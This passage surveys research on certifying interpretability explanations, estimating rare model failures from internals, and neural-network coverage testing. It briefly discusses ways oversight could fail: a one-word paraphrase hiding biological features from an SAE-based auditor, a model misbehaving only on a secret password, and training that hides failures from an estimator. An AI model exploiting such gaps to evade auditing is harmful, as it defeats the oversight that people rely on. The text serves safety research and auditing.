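To study existing models, researchers trained a sparse model alongside a dense one and used learned maps, called bridges, to translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's feature for the type of quotation mark and mapped the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar intervention on a second task had a weaker effect. The sparse model only describes the dense one here, so a proof about the sparse model would apply to the dense one only if somebody also proved that the two agree.

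## Proving that an explanation holds for every input in a region

A verifier can prove that two networks agree if they are first joined into a single network that computes the difference between their outputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) used this method for circuits. Later that year, *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) used it for the sparse autoencoders and transcoders that researchers use to interpret language models.

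The usual tests of faithfulness check a circuit on only a sample of inputs. That may be enough if the circuit serves as a hint, but a circuit used as a premise in a proof must also hold on the untested inputs, and even a small box around one image contains infinitely many of them.

### Two definitions of a robust circuit

Suppose a network computes 2·ReLU(a) + ReLU(b − 1), and a researcher claims that the first neuron alone is the circuit. At the input (1, 1.1), the network outputs 2.1. With the second neuron fixed at zero, it outputs 2, so the circuit is off by only 0.1 and would pass most tests.

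Now let each input move by up to 0.2. When b reaches 1.3, the second neuron's activation is 0.3, and the circuit is off by that much. Hadad and colleagues call a circuit input-robust, with tolerance δ, if

|f_C(z) − f(z)| ≤ δ for every input z in the region,

where f is the network and f_C is the circuit with everything outside it held at fixed values. The circuit in the example is input-robust for δ = 0.3 but not for δ = 0.25.

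Fixing the other components at zero is somewhat arbitrary, because the network may never produce those zeros. Hadad and colleagues therefore add a second definition. A circuit is patching-robust if its output on a given input x stays within δ of f(x) when the components outside it are set to their values on any other input z in the region. In the example, the second neuron's activation is 0.1 at (1, 1.1) and ranges from 0 to 0.3 over the box. Replacing 0.1 with any value in that range changes the output by at most 0.2, so the circuit is patching-robust for δ = 0.25, although it is not input-robust. Patching robustness resembles the worst-case ablation that Gross and colleagues used in their compact proofs, but it only allows combinations of activations that some input in the region produces.

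### Joining the network and the circuit

Most verifiers accept only one network, so Hadad and colleagues combine the circuit and the full network into a single network, which they call a siamese encoding. Both parts receive the same input, and the verifier bounds the difference between their outputs.

Bounding the two networks separately would give too loose a bound on their difference. In the example, the full network's output lies between 1.6 and 2.7 over the box, and the circuit's lies between 1.6 and 2.4. From these ranges alone, the outputs could differ by as much as 1.1. In the joint network, both outputs depend on the same a and b, so the two copies of 2·ReLU(a) cancel and the verifier gets the correct bound of 0.3.

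To prove patching-robustness, the verifier gives the circuit copy a fixed input x and the full-network copy an input z that ranges over the region. Extra connections copy the activations of components outside the circuit from the full network into the circuit. The verifier then compares the circuit's output with f(x), which is a known number. Proving both properties at once takes three copies.

### How often sampled circuits fail

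Hadad and colleagues tried this on four small image networks. The components are the 31 neurons in the MNIST digit network and the convolutional filters in the other three. Each filter detects one small pattern across the image. The procedure starts with the full network and works from the last layer to the first, dropping each component whose removal keeps the circuit within the tolerance. The sampled version checks this on three images, and the certified version uses α,β-CROWN to prove it for every input in boxes around the same three images.

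| Network | Components | Radius of box | Sampled circuits that are input-robust | Mean size, sampled | Mean size, certified | Mean time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 72 filters | 0.015 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST digits | 31 neurons | 0.01 | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| German traffic signs | 48 filters | 0.001 | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
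| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 0.005 | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The sampled circuits took less than a third of a second each. Every certified circuit is robust by construction, because the procedure removes a component only after the verifier has proved that the removal is safe. Robustness required only 0.7 to 3.3 extra components on average.

The comparison is slightly biased toward the certified method because the sampled version doesn't test altered images, so it can't detect failures inside the box. A PGD attack on each candidate circuit would have been a stronger baseline, and probably much faster than verification. The percentages also exclude cases where the verifier timed out while checking a sampled circuit, but these were only 1% to 5% of the total.

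On the runway images, Hadad and colleagues found that 62% of the sampled circuits were robust at a radius of 0.001 and 2% at 0.01. These results are milder than the paper's claim that even infinitesimal perturbations break sampled circuits.

The certified circuits have the opposite problem, which is that they grow with the radius. At 0.05 on MNIST, no sampled circuit was robust, and the certified ones kept 28.75 of the 31 neurons on average. On the runway images at 0.01, they kept 7.9 of the 8 filters. A circuit that contains nearly the whole network is certainly faithful, but it explains almost nothing. (For comparison, the adversarial attacks on MNIST that Geng and colleagues considered allow a radius of 0.3.)

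The results also depend on which scores are compared. In the main experiments on the three classifiers, the tolerance applies only to the correct label's score, so a circuit can stay within it and still predict a different label if another score rises. When Hadad and colleagues required all ten MNIST scores to stay within 4 of the network's, only 6% of the sampled circuits were robust, and the certified circuits needed 28 of the 31 neurons. When they instead required the correct label to keep at least half its original lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampled circuits were robust, with about five neurons each, and the certified circuits had about twelve.

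### Robustness to patching

The results for patching look similar. Depending on the network, between 38% and 58% of the circuits found by setting the other components to zero were patching-robust, compared with between 33% and 63% of those found by setting the other components to their average activations. Finding each certified circuit took up to 90 minutes. The evidence is weakest for the CIFAR-10 network, where Hadad and colleagues excluded 31% of cases because the verifier ran out of time.

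On MNIST, however, the certified circuits were smaller than the others, with 17 neurons against 19 or 20, and had only 11 at half the radius. A small circuit can pass this test because the replacement activations come from images almost identical to the original, so they still carry most of the information about it. At a radius of zero, the replacements would be the network's own activations, and even a circuit with no components would pass. Patching-robustness in a small box therefore shows that small changes outside the circuit don't matter much, which is weaker than the usual claim that the circuit produces the network's behavior by itself.

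### Four meanings of "minimal"

Researchers prefer small circuits because they are easier to understand. But a procedure that removes one component at a time can stop before it reaches the smallest circuit, and Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network built from XOR. The XOR of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same, so the XOR of anything with itself is 0. Their network takes two bits, x₁ and x₂, and outputs the XOR of six components:

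- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂
- v₆ = x₂ XOR x₂ = 0

The copies cancel in pairs, so the network outputs x₂. A circuit counts as faithful here if it outputs x₂ for all four possible inputs.

A circuit is quasi-minimal if it is faithful and has at least one component whose removal makes it unfaithful. The full network is quasi-minimal because it needs v₁, even though v₆ does nothing. A circuit is locally minimal if it is faithful and removing any single component makes it unfaithful. For example, {v₁, v₂, v₃} is locally minimal, and removing v₂ alone makes it unfaithful because v₃ remains. But removing both v₂ and v₃ leaves {v₁}, which is faithful, so the circuit is still larger than it needs to be.

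In a subset-minimal circuit, no smaller selection of its components is faithful. {v₂, v₄} qualifies, because x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) is x₂ and neither component is enough alone. Finally, a cardinally minimal circuit is one of the smallest faithful circuits in the whole network. Here that is {v₁}. (Hadad and colleagues use {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} to illustrate quasi-minimality, but removing any one of those five breaks the circuit, so it is locally minimal as well.)

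The example also shows that even a complete proof of faithfulness may leave two different accounts of the mechanism possible, which matters more for interpretability than the size of the circuit. The circuits {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} have no component in common, but both match the network on every possible input. Both also pass the patching test, because in each case the remaining components cancel out regardless of which input their values come from. One circuit reads x₂ directly, while the other reconstructs it from x₁ and x₁ XOR x₂. These two accounts resemble the contradictory explanations that Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe.

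### How hard it is to find the best circuit

With n components there are 2^n possible circuits. For the 31-neuron network that is about 2 billion, far too many to verify one by one. The cheaper procedures differ in how many candidates they check and in how small a circuit they guarantee:

- A binary search needs about log₂ n checks, or five for this network, and guarantees only a quasi-minimal circuit.
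- A single pass through the components needs n checks, or 31. It passes through a quasi-minimal circuit and often ends with a smaller one.
- Repeating the pass until nothing more can go needs up to n(n + 1)/2 checks, or 496, and guarantees a locally minimal circuit.

Each check is itself a verification problem, and deciding whether even one neuron belongs in a circuit can be as hard as 3SAT. A small addition to Soltanalian's 3SAT network shows this. The network outputs g, one third of the number of satisfied clauses. If there are m clauses, we can add a final neuron h = ReLU(g − (m − 1)/3) and make h the output. If some assignment satisfies every clause, h reaches 1/3. If no assignment does, g never exceeds (m − 1)/3 and h is always 0. With a tolerance of 0.1, a circuit can therefore leave out h exactly when the formula has no solution.

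Hadad and colleagues limited each check to 45 seconds of branch and bound. The CIFAR-10 runs averaged about 41 seconds per filter, which is close to the limit, so some filters may be in the certified circuits only because the verifier ran out of time to prove that they could be removed.

A single pass is guaranteed to end at a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that faithfulness is monotonic if the circuit must be both input-robust and patching-robust, the patching region includes the input region, and any mixture of activations from different inputs in the patching region could also come from a single input there. The last condition is very demanding. The XOR network violates it because v₂ and v₃ always have the same value, so no single input can produce a mixture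 in which one is 0 and the other is 1. Faithfulness isn't monotonic in that network, since {v₁} passes both tests but {v₁, v₂} fails. Trained networks also contain neurons whose activations depend on one another, so the guarantee may rarely apply to them exactly.

If faithfulness is monotonic, it is also possible to find the smallest faithful circuit without trying them all. A blocking set is a set of components whose removal from the full network breaks faithfulness. Every faithful circuit must include at least one member of every blocking set. If the blocking sets are {a} and {b, c}, for example, the smallest circuit is {a, b} or {a, c}. Finding the smallest selection that includes a member of every set is an NP-complete problem, but modern solvers often handle it well. Using only some of the blocking sets gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit. Hadad and colleagues looked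 for blocking sets with up to three members on MNIST, and in some runs the size of the circuit from a single pass matched this bound, so no smaller faithful circuit could exist.

### Do features survive a change of wording?

Most people interpret language models with SAEs and transcoders, rather than with circuits made of neurons or filters, and read an explanation from the labels of the active features. If a label is to support a safety decision, its feature should stay active when somebody rephrases the request.

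Ladner and Althoff tested this on five open-weight language models: OpenAI's GPT-2, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B, and DeepSeek's small reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B. They chose a target word in each sentence and changed the words before it by replacing one word or every content word with synonyms, or by having a language model reword the sentence. They compared the 20 most active features at the target word before and after the change using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features in both lists by the number in at least one.

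For the GPT-2 SAE, the overlap in the worst layer was 0.27 after one synonym substitution and 0.05 after a full rewording, so eight or nine of the 20 features remained after the first change and about two after the second. The GPT-2 transcoder had the highest overlap, at 0.70 and 0.38. The other models were in between, and their SAEs weren't consistently better or worse than their transcoders.

But these numbers describe points in activation space, not real sentences. Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations for all the paraphrases of a sentence and drew a box around them, from the lowest to the highest value in each coordinate. They then used PGD to search the box for the point where the fewest features survived. If two paraphrases gave the activations (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box would also contain (0, 1), which neither produces. GPT-2's activations have 768 coordinates, so the box can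 contain a great many such combinations.

The paper's opening example has this weakness. The input is a sentence about how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment, and the attack removes all four biological features from the eight most active. The paper offers "somebody" for "someone" as the synonym. But the features disappear at a point that PGD found inside the box, and the paper doesn't show that the reworded sentence has the same effect. If it did, changing that one word would hide the biological meaning from an auditor, which would be alarming.

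Some sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that seem interpretable often fail to activate on text similar to the passages that activate them. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested features from an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they gave a language model passages that activate it, had the model write ten similar ones, and counted how many also activated the feature. Of 1,347 features that scored well on an automated interpretability test, 82 (6%) activated on at most half of the new passages, and 23 activated on at most a fifth. Human raters judged 79% of the passages that failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it. The failures therefore seem to come from the features rather than from badly written passages.

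Most of the interpretable features in this experiment responded reliably. But Tian and colleagues had already excluded 79% of the features in SAEs of this size, because they were rare or stopped responding when a passage was shortened. They also found that wider SAEs had lower average sensitivity, so making an SAE larger doesn't fix the problem. Even if most features are reliable, an adversary can exploit a failure in the one that an auditor relies on.

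### Certifying an SAE or a transcoder

Ladner and Althoff point out that stable features aren't enough. An SAE that produced the same harmless features for every input would have perfect overlap but be useless. They therefore also measure the faithfulness gap, the largest error over the whole box in any coordinate of the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. For a transcoder, the gap is the largest difference between its output and that of the layer it replaces.

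The method is again to join the two networks and bound their difference. PGD searches for the largest error, which gives a lower bound on the maximum difference, and a verifier called CORA proves an upper bound. The main obstacle is the width of an SAE, which for GPT-2 has 24,576 features for 768 coordinates. CORA approximates each feature's activation by a straight line plus an error term, as in the linear bounds for ReLU. The linear maps from coordinates to features and back then combine into a single 768 × 768 matrix, which reduces the computation for the SAE by a factor of 32. The median time was about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop.

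In layer 1 of GPT-2, they proved that the SAE's error is typically below 1, which is about as much as rephrasing changes the activations. The gap widens in later layers, and they doubt that the features there can still be interpreted meaningfully. The errors that PGD finds grow as well, so the gap widens not only because the verifier loses precision.

The precision does matter for larger changes. In layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, PGD found a median error of 0.055 for one-word changes, and the verifier proved a bound of 0.225. For full rewordings, PGD found 0.187 and the verifier proved 1.935, so the true worst-case error could be anywhere in a tenfold range. This SAE keeps only the 32 strongest of its 131,072 features on any input. For full rewordings, the verifier couldn't classify 131,037 of the features as kept or dropped.

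### Training for a tighter bound

Ladner and Althoff then retrained the SAE for layer 6 of GPT-2 and included the size of the verifier's error region in the training objective. The certified bound on the gap fell by about 90%. The SAE also became sparser, averaging 14 active features per input instead of 74.

The remaining gap is very large. With the default settings, the median certified bound after retraining was about 50, while the median box extended only about 0.7 from its centre in its widest direction. The proof therefore does not rule out an SAE error in some coordinate around 70 times larger than any change in wording that the box represents. For boxes with a radius of 0.01 in every coordinate, retraining even worsened the median bound, from 11 to 30. The retrained SAEs seem less accurate on ordinary activations but more stable when those activations change.

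Retraining also did not make the features much more stable. The verifier could prove for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that they stay among the top 20 throughout the box. Ladner and Althoff suggest that the instability comes from the model itself. GPT-2 changes its prediction of the next token on 21% of the one-word paraphrases, and a faithful SAE should produce different features when the model's computation changes. This is a fair point, but it leaves the other 79% of paraphrases unexplained, and the 21% figure is for real sentences, while the feature results are for points in a box. A more direct test would insert the activations that PGD found into GPT-2 and check whether the prediction changes.

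These proofs also start in the middle of the model. Ladner and Althoff build the box at each layer from recorded activations, because propagating a set of input sentences through all the earlier layers gives bounds too loose to use. An unrecorded paraphrase could fall outside the box, and then the proof wouldn't cover it. They propose to link the layers by proving that every point in one layer's box ends up inside the next layer's box. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes they used are about five times too small for this. Larger boxes would loosen the bounds on the SAE.

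### Verification in the service of interpretability

A verifier can take an explanation that researchers have checked only on sampled inputs and prove that it holds throughout a region. Here verification helps interpretability, whereas Huang and colleagues hoped that interpretability would make verification easier. The verifier's limits also restrict which explanations can be proved. Hadad and colleagues certified circuits in networks with at most 72 filters, and Ladner and Althoff could handle language models only one layer at a time. A bug in the verifier could also cause it to certify a false explanation, though Ladner and Althoff used Lean, a program for formal proofs, to check the steps they added to the verifier's method.

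In principle, a certified circuit could help verify the full network. Suppose a verifier has proved that, for every input in a box, each of the circuit's scores is within δ of the network's. If the circuit's top label also provably leads every other label by more than 2δ throughout the box, the network must choose the same label, because its score for that label is at most δ lower than the circuit's and its score for any other label is at most δ higher. Without a bound on the difference between their scores, a proof about a simplified model would not apply to the original.

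To certify the circuit, the verifier has to analyse the full network and the circuit together, which is usually at least as hard as proving the property of the network directly. With δ = 4, the tolerance that Hadad and colleagues used when they compared all ten MNIST scores, the circuit's top label would also need a lead of more than 8 to guarantee that the network chose the same label. A certified circuit could still save time if it were much smaller than the network and people reused it to prove many properties over the same region, but the MNIST circuits certified at that tolerance kept 28 of the 31 neurons.

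## Estimating rare failures from a network's internals

Verifiers can certify explanations only for small networks or single layers, so people mostly rely on random tests for larger systems. Random tests often miss rare failures. If a model fails on one input in a million, 100,000 random tests will miss the failure about 90% of the time ((1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000 ≈ 0.905). About three million tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million. Even at one failure per million, a model that answers a billion requests would fail about a thousand times.

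The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is looking for something between a proof and a random test. It has described its work as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification. Its methods analyse a network's weights, as a verifier does, but produce a best guess instead of a bound. The compact proofs of Gross and colleagues had to allow for all the noise in the weights adding up, but a best guess can be based on the assumption that it mostly cancels.

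### The presumption of independence

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from a rule that mathematicians already use informally. If we know how likely two events are but nothing about how they are related, we estimate the chance that both happen by multiplying their probabilities. If we later find a relation, we revise the estimate.

Suppose a network fails when two of its neurons, ReLU(u + v − 1.9) and ReLU(v + w − 1.9), are both active. The inputs u, v and w are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each neuron is active on 0.5% of inputs, so the first estimate of the failure rate is 0.005², or one in 40,000.

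But both neurons take v as an input, so a high v makes both more likely to be active. If v = 1 − t, with t below 0.1, then u and w must each exceed 0.9 + t, and each does so with probability 0.1 − t. Averaging (0.1 − t)² over all values of v gives 0.1³/3, or one in 3,000, which is about 13 times the first estimate.

If we replace the second neuron with ReLU(w − v − 0.9), it is still active on 0.5% of inputs, so the first estimate doesn't change. But one neuron is now active only when v is above 0.9 and the other only when v is below 0.1, so the network never fails. In both versions we can find the correction from the weights, without running the network.

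An uncorrected estimate can assign a very high probability to a false conclusion. About one in every ln x numbers near x is prime. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 1 is prime" as independent, we conclude with probability 1 that infinitely many pairs of consecutive numbers are both prime. But 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues stress that the probabilities in such arguments account only for chance, not for the possibility that someone has overlooked a relation.

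Noticing a true relation can even make an estimate worse. For primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, the presumption of independence gives about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles the estimate. Similar corrections for divisibility by 3, 5, 7 and so on then reduce it to about 1.32 times the original. Correcting only for oddness therefore leaves the estimate further from the final figure than making no correction at all.

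Christiano and colleagues want to turn this reasoning into a program, which they call a heuristic estimator. It would take a quantity and a set of arguments about it, and return a best guess. Unlike a proof checker, which needs a valid proof, it would always give a number. They list six properties it should have. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates, and it should accept anything that has a proof. They knew of no estimator with all six. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores a further requirement, that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors.

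### Rare outputs of small language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) turned the problem into a benchmark. The task is to estimate how often a transformer with one, two or four layers gives a particular token the highest score as the next token when its input is random text. The benchmark uses eight kinds of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or English words in random order.

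To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They then picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs of the model, which is usually too few for the token to appear even once in random sampling.

Two of the methods use importance sampling to search for inputs that produce the token. They draw promising inputs more often than they naturally occur, then correct for this by giving each success less weight. If a method makes an input 1,000 times as common, each success on that input counts as 1/1,000 of a success. One method uses gradients to find helpful input tokens for each position separately. The other changes one token at a time, using a procedure adapted from an attack on chatbots, and can find tokens that work only in combination.

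The other two methods extrapolate from internal activations or output scores. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) records the activations just before the model computes its token scores, and splits each into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. It treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part. In principle, 65,536 activations give about 4.3 billion combinations, enough to detect very rare outputs. A simpler baseline fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

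Both searches did better than QLD, and QLD did better than the bell curve, which was barely better than guessing a constant. But this ranking depends on how Wu and Hilton scored the estimates. If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, their loss is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, but only 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, which the methods often returned. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which someone auditing a real model wouldn't have.

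Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reran the benchmark with a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero, so they didn't need the adjustment. The searches often found no input that produced the rarest tokens and so returned zero. QLD's estimates were generally too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Its weakness is that it treats uncorrelated quantities as independent, when they can still depend on each other. For instance, if x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then x and x² are uncorrelated even though x determines x².

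Parulekar and Liu also propose a method that reaches a rare event in stages. A probability of one in a million is the product of six steps of one in ten. The method starts with many activations, keeps those closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, it beat all the earlier methods they tested on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, QLD beat it. The new method also relies on an assumed distribution of activations, and some of its estimates were far too low because that distribution fitted the extremes poorly.

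The two approaches produce different errors when their assumptions are wrong. A search uses a guess about promising inputs only to choose which ones to try, so any failure it finds is real, but it can miss failures and wrongly estimate their probability as zero. QLD assumes independence, and no later step checks whether a real input could produce the combined activations, so it can count failures that no real input would cause.

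These methods use gradients, scores or the activations of one layer and don't need an explanation of how the model works, so the benchmark provides little evidence about whether interpretability helps. Wu and Hilton's best argument for using such an explanation is the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function designed to make it infeasible to find an input that gives a chosen output. Anyone who knows what the model computes can still estimate the probability of that output by treating outputs as random.

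### Forecasts from outputs alone

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict rare failures without using the model's internals. A query that seems harmless may still produce a bad answer once in many attempts. They call the chance of this the query's elicitation probability, and they forecast how high the largest elicitation probability will get as the number of queries grows.

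Suppose the highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁴ among 100 queries and 10⁻² among 1,000. The exponent has halved with a tenfold increase in queries. If this pattern continues, the highest probability will be 10⁻¹ among 10,000 queries and 10^−0.5, or about 32%, among 100,000. Jones and colleagues fit a trend of this form to the ten highest probabilities in their sample. Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect this trend, because the extremes of many different distributions behave alike.

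The tests mainly used requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances. Of the forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, including some with only 100 queries, the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50. Most experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than sampling many full answers.

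Unlike the methods in Wu and Hilton's benchmark, this one has worked on commercial models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and on behaviours that matter. But Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, and always with new queries from the same source as the old ones. The method would probably fail on a model that misbehaves only when a query contains a secret password, because queries without the password would show no trend towards the failure. The model's weights might still contain evidence of the failure that a method that reads them could use.

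### Estimates from the weights

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example of how understanding a network could improve on random sampling. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, and we can tell from the network's structure that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Random sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to detect it, while estimating the three conditions' probabilities separately would take about three million.

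ARC conjectures that something similar is possible for every network. According to its matching sampling principle, each network has an explanation, at most about as long as the network itself, that lets an estimator do at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computation. The explanation could be as hard for people to read as the weights, provided that an algorithm can use it.

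The clearest result so far is for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output of fully connected ReLU networks without running them on any input. For example, if the input to a single ReLU neuron is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the neuron's average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An average over 1,000 random draws would typically be off by about 0.018.

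In a deeper network, the inputs to later neurons don't follow exact bell curves, and the neurons are statistically dependent. The algorithm therefore summarizes the activations at each layer, computing each summary from the previous layer's. A summary includes the activations' means, variances and covariances, and can include higher-order terms that describe departures from a bell curve. More terms take more computation but usually give a better estimate if the network is wide enough.

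These estimates beat sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations. In networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions had mean squared errors about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The algorithms also often take longer to run, which Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes to unoptimised code.

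The advantage is larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether its input exceeds 3, and estimated how often it does. Their algorithm had a relative error below 30% for probabilities around one in 570,000, using about as much computation as 5,700 random samples. That many samples would almost always include no such event.

Training is the main obstacle to using the algorithm on real networks. In a random network, the higher-order terms it leaves out tend to be small, but training can make particular ones important. The centre hopes to build an explanation that identifies which terms to track, and to update it at every training step. In 2025 it reported partial progress on one-hidden-layer networks in which only the final layer's weights are trained.

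Much work remains. Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. One with 432 parameters finds the position of the second-largest number in a list of ten. According to *AlgZoo*, matching random sampling on that network would be "a major research breakthrough".

### Using an estimate that has no guarantee

The obvious objection is that such an estimate can't certify anything. In the example with two neurons, someone who overlooked the shared input would report a failure rate of one in 40,000 when the true rate was one in 3,000. They couldn't detect the mistake from the estimate alone, but they could by running a million random tests. Sampling also comes with a statistical guarantee that a heuristic estimate lacks.

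One reply is that the failures that matter most are too rare to estimate by sampling, and the networks are too large for proofs. Christiano and colleagues argue that heuristic estimates are easier to get than proofs because a proof has to rule out every relation that could change the answer. This explains why estimates are worth having, but they are still not guarantees. A high estimate is useful because it gives researchers a reason to look for an actual failure. If somebody cites a low estimate as evidence that a system is safe, their argument depends on the estimate being accurate.

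The Alignment Research Center's more ambitious reply is to guarantee the method instead of each estimate. One algorithm would follow the network's training and produce an explanation, which the estimator would use without checking. The centre argues that nobody would need to check individual explanations if the two algorithms were provably accurate on average over the randomness in training. Wu and colleagues have proved such a result for wide random networks with polynomial activation functions. It remains a hope for trained networks, and even if the average error over training runs were small, the error could be large for the one network that a company deploys.

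Estimates could also help make a model safer before anyone tries to certify it. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* proposes training a model until its estimated rate of catastrophe is acceptably low. Ordinary training may never encounter a rare catastrophe, but an estimate of the risk could give training a quantity to reduce. However, training can lower the estimate either by making failures rarer or by replacing them with failures the estimator misses. The plan therefore depends on an estimator that stays accurate while the model is trained against it.

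Researchers can check an estimator on events common enough to sample, but passing that check doesn't show that it works on rarer events. In Parulekar and Liu's experiments, QLD overestimated probabilities most for the rarest tokens, whose probabilities an auditor couldn't check by sampling.

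## Coverage criteria built on explanations

A tester who has neither a proof nor a trustworthy estimate of the failure rate can still use a coverage criterion. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found in *DeepXplore* that code coverage, the usual criterion for ordinary software, doesn't work for neural networks. In most of the systems tested, a single random input executed 100% of the code, because every input goes through the same arithmetic, but it activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. They proposed counting the neurons that the tests activate instead.

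### Counting neurons

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold t on at least one test. For example, take two inputs a and b, each between 0 and 1, and four neurons:

- p = ReLU(a − b)
- q = ReLU(b − a)
- r = ReLU(a + b − 1)
- s = ReLU(a − 0.9)

With t = 0, the test (0.8, 0.4) activates p and r, so coverage is 50%. Adding (0.2, 0.6) activates q and raises coverage to 75%, and adding (1, 0) activates s and raises it to 100%. Coverage depends heavily on the threshold. At t = 0.25, the same three tests cover only p and q, and no test could cover s, because its activation never exceeds 0.1.

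Suppose that the network fails whenever q and s are both active. This happens for the 0.5% of inputs where a is above 0.9 and b is greater than a. None of the three tests is one of these inputs, even though the tests achieve complete coverage at t = 0. Pei and colleagues' motivating example has the same problem. They imagine a classifier that mistakes a clown for a car because the "nose" and "red" neurons are both active, a combination that random tests are unlikely to include. But a photograph of an ordinary face and one of a red car would cover both neurons without revealing the mistake.

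Neuron coverage was attractive because it needs no labels, gives a percentage, and can be raised with gradients. DeepXplore, the tool that Pei and colleagues built around it, takes several networks trained for the same task and an input on which they all agree. It then changes the input to increase

(the other networks' confidence in the original label) − λ₁·(one chosen network's confidence in it) + λ₂·(the activation of a neuron that no test has activated yet).

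If the networks disagree, at least one of them is probably wrong, so nobody has to label the new input. One driving network correctly turned left on a photograph, but on a darker version it turned right, into the guard rail. DeepXplore found thousands of such errors in 15 networks, about one per second on a laptop. Its tests had 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of random inputs, and 33.2% higher than adversarial examples.

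These errors are real whether or not neuron coverage is a good measure. But they don't show that the coverage term helped find them, because DeepXplore also searches directly for disagreements.

### Higher coverage without more failures

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that earlier successes probably came from adversarial search, not high coverage. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) then examined the effect of deliberately raising coverage in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They modified two adversarial attacks, PGD and Carlini–Wagner, by adding a term that spreads activation more evenly over a layer's neurons. They varied the term's weight and other settings to produce 2,095 test sets of 100 images each for eight networks.

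If high coverage makes tests better, test sets with higher coverage should fool the networks more often. Harel-Canada and colleagues checked this by correlating coverage with attack success, and called a correlation strong if its magnitude was at least 0.7. Of 64 combinations of network, attack and threshold, only 2 gave a strong positive correlation and 33 gave a negative one. Changing the threshold alone could reverse the result. For one ten-layer digit classifier, the correlation with the success of the Carlini–Wagner attack was −0.67 at a threshold of 0 and 0.76 at 0.2.

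The negative correlations may partly reflect the experiment's design. An attack that must also raise coverage has less freedom to fool the network, and the average success rate fell from 65% without the coverage term to 35% at its largest weight. But any tester who pursues both aims at once would face the same trade-off.

Raising coverage also tended to make the images look less natural. It made the predicted labels less evenly distributed, because some labels activate more neurons than others. In one case the researchers started with 30 images of each digit and altered them to raise coverage, after which the network labelled 45% of them as 8.

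All these attacks altered the images. For natural images, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and Bagherzadeh (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, also conclude that coverage criteria may not help testers find more faults.

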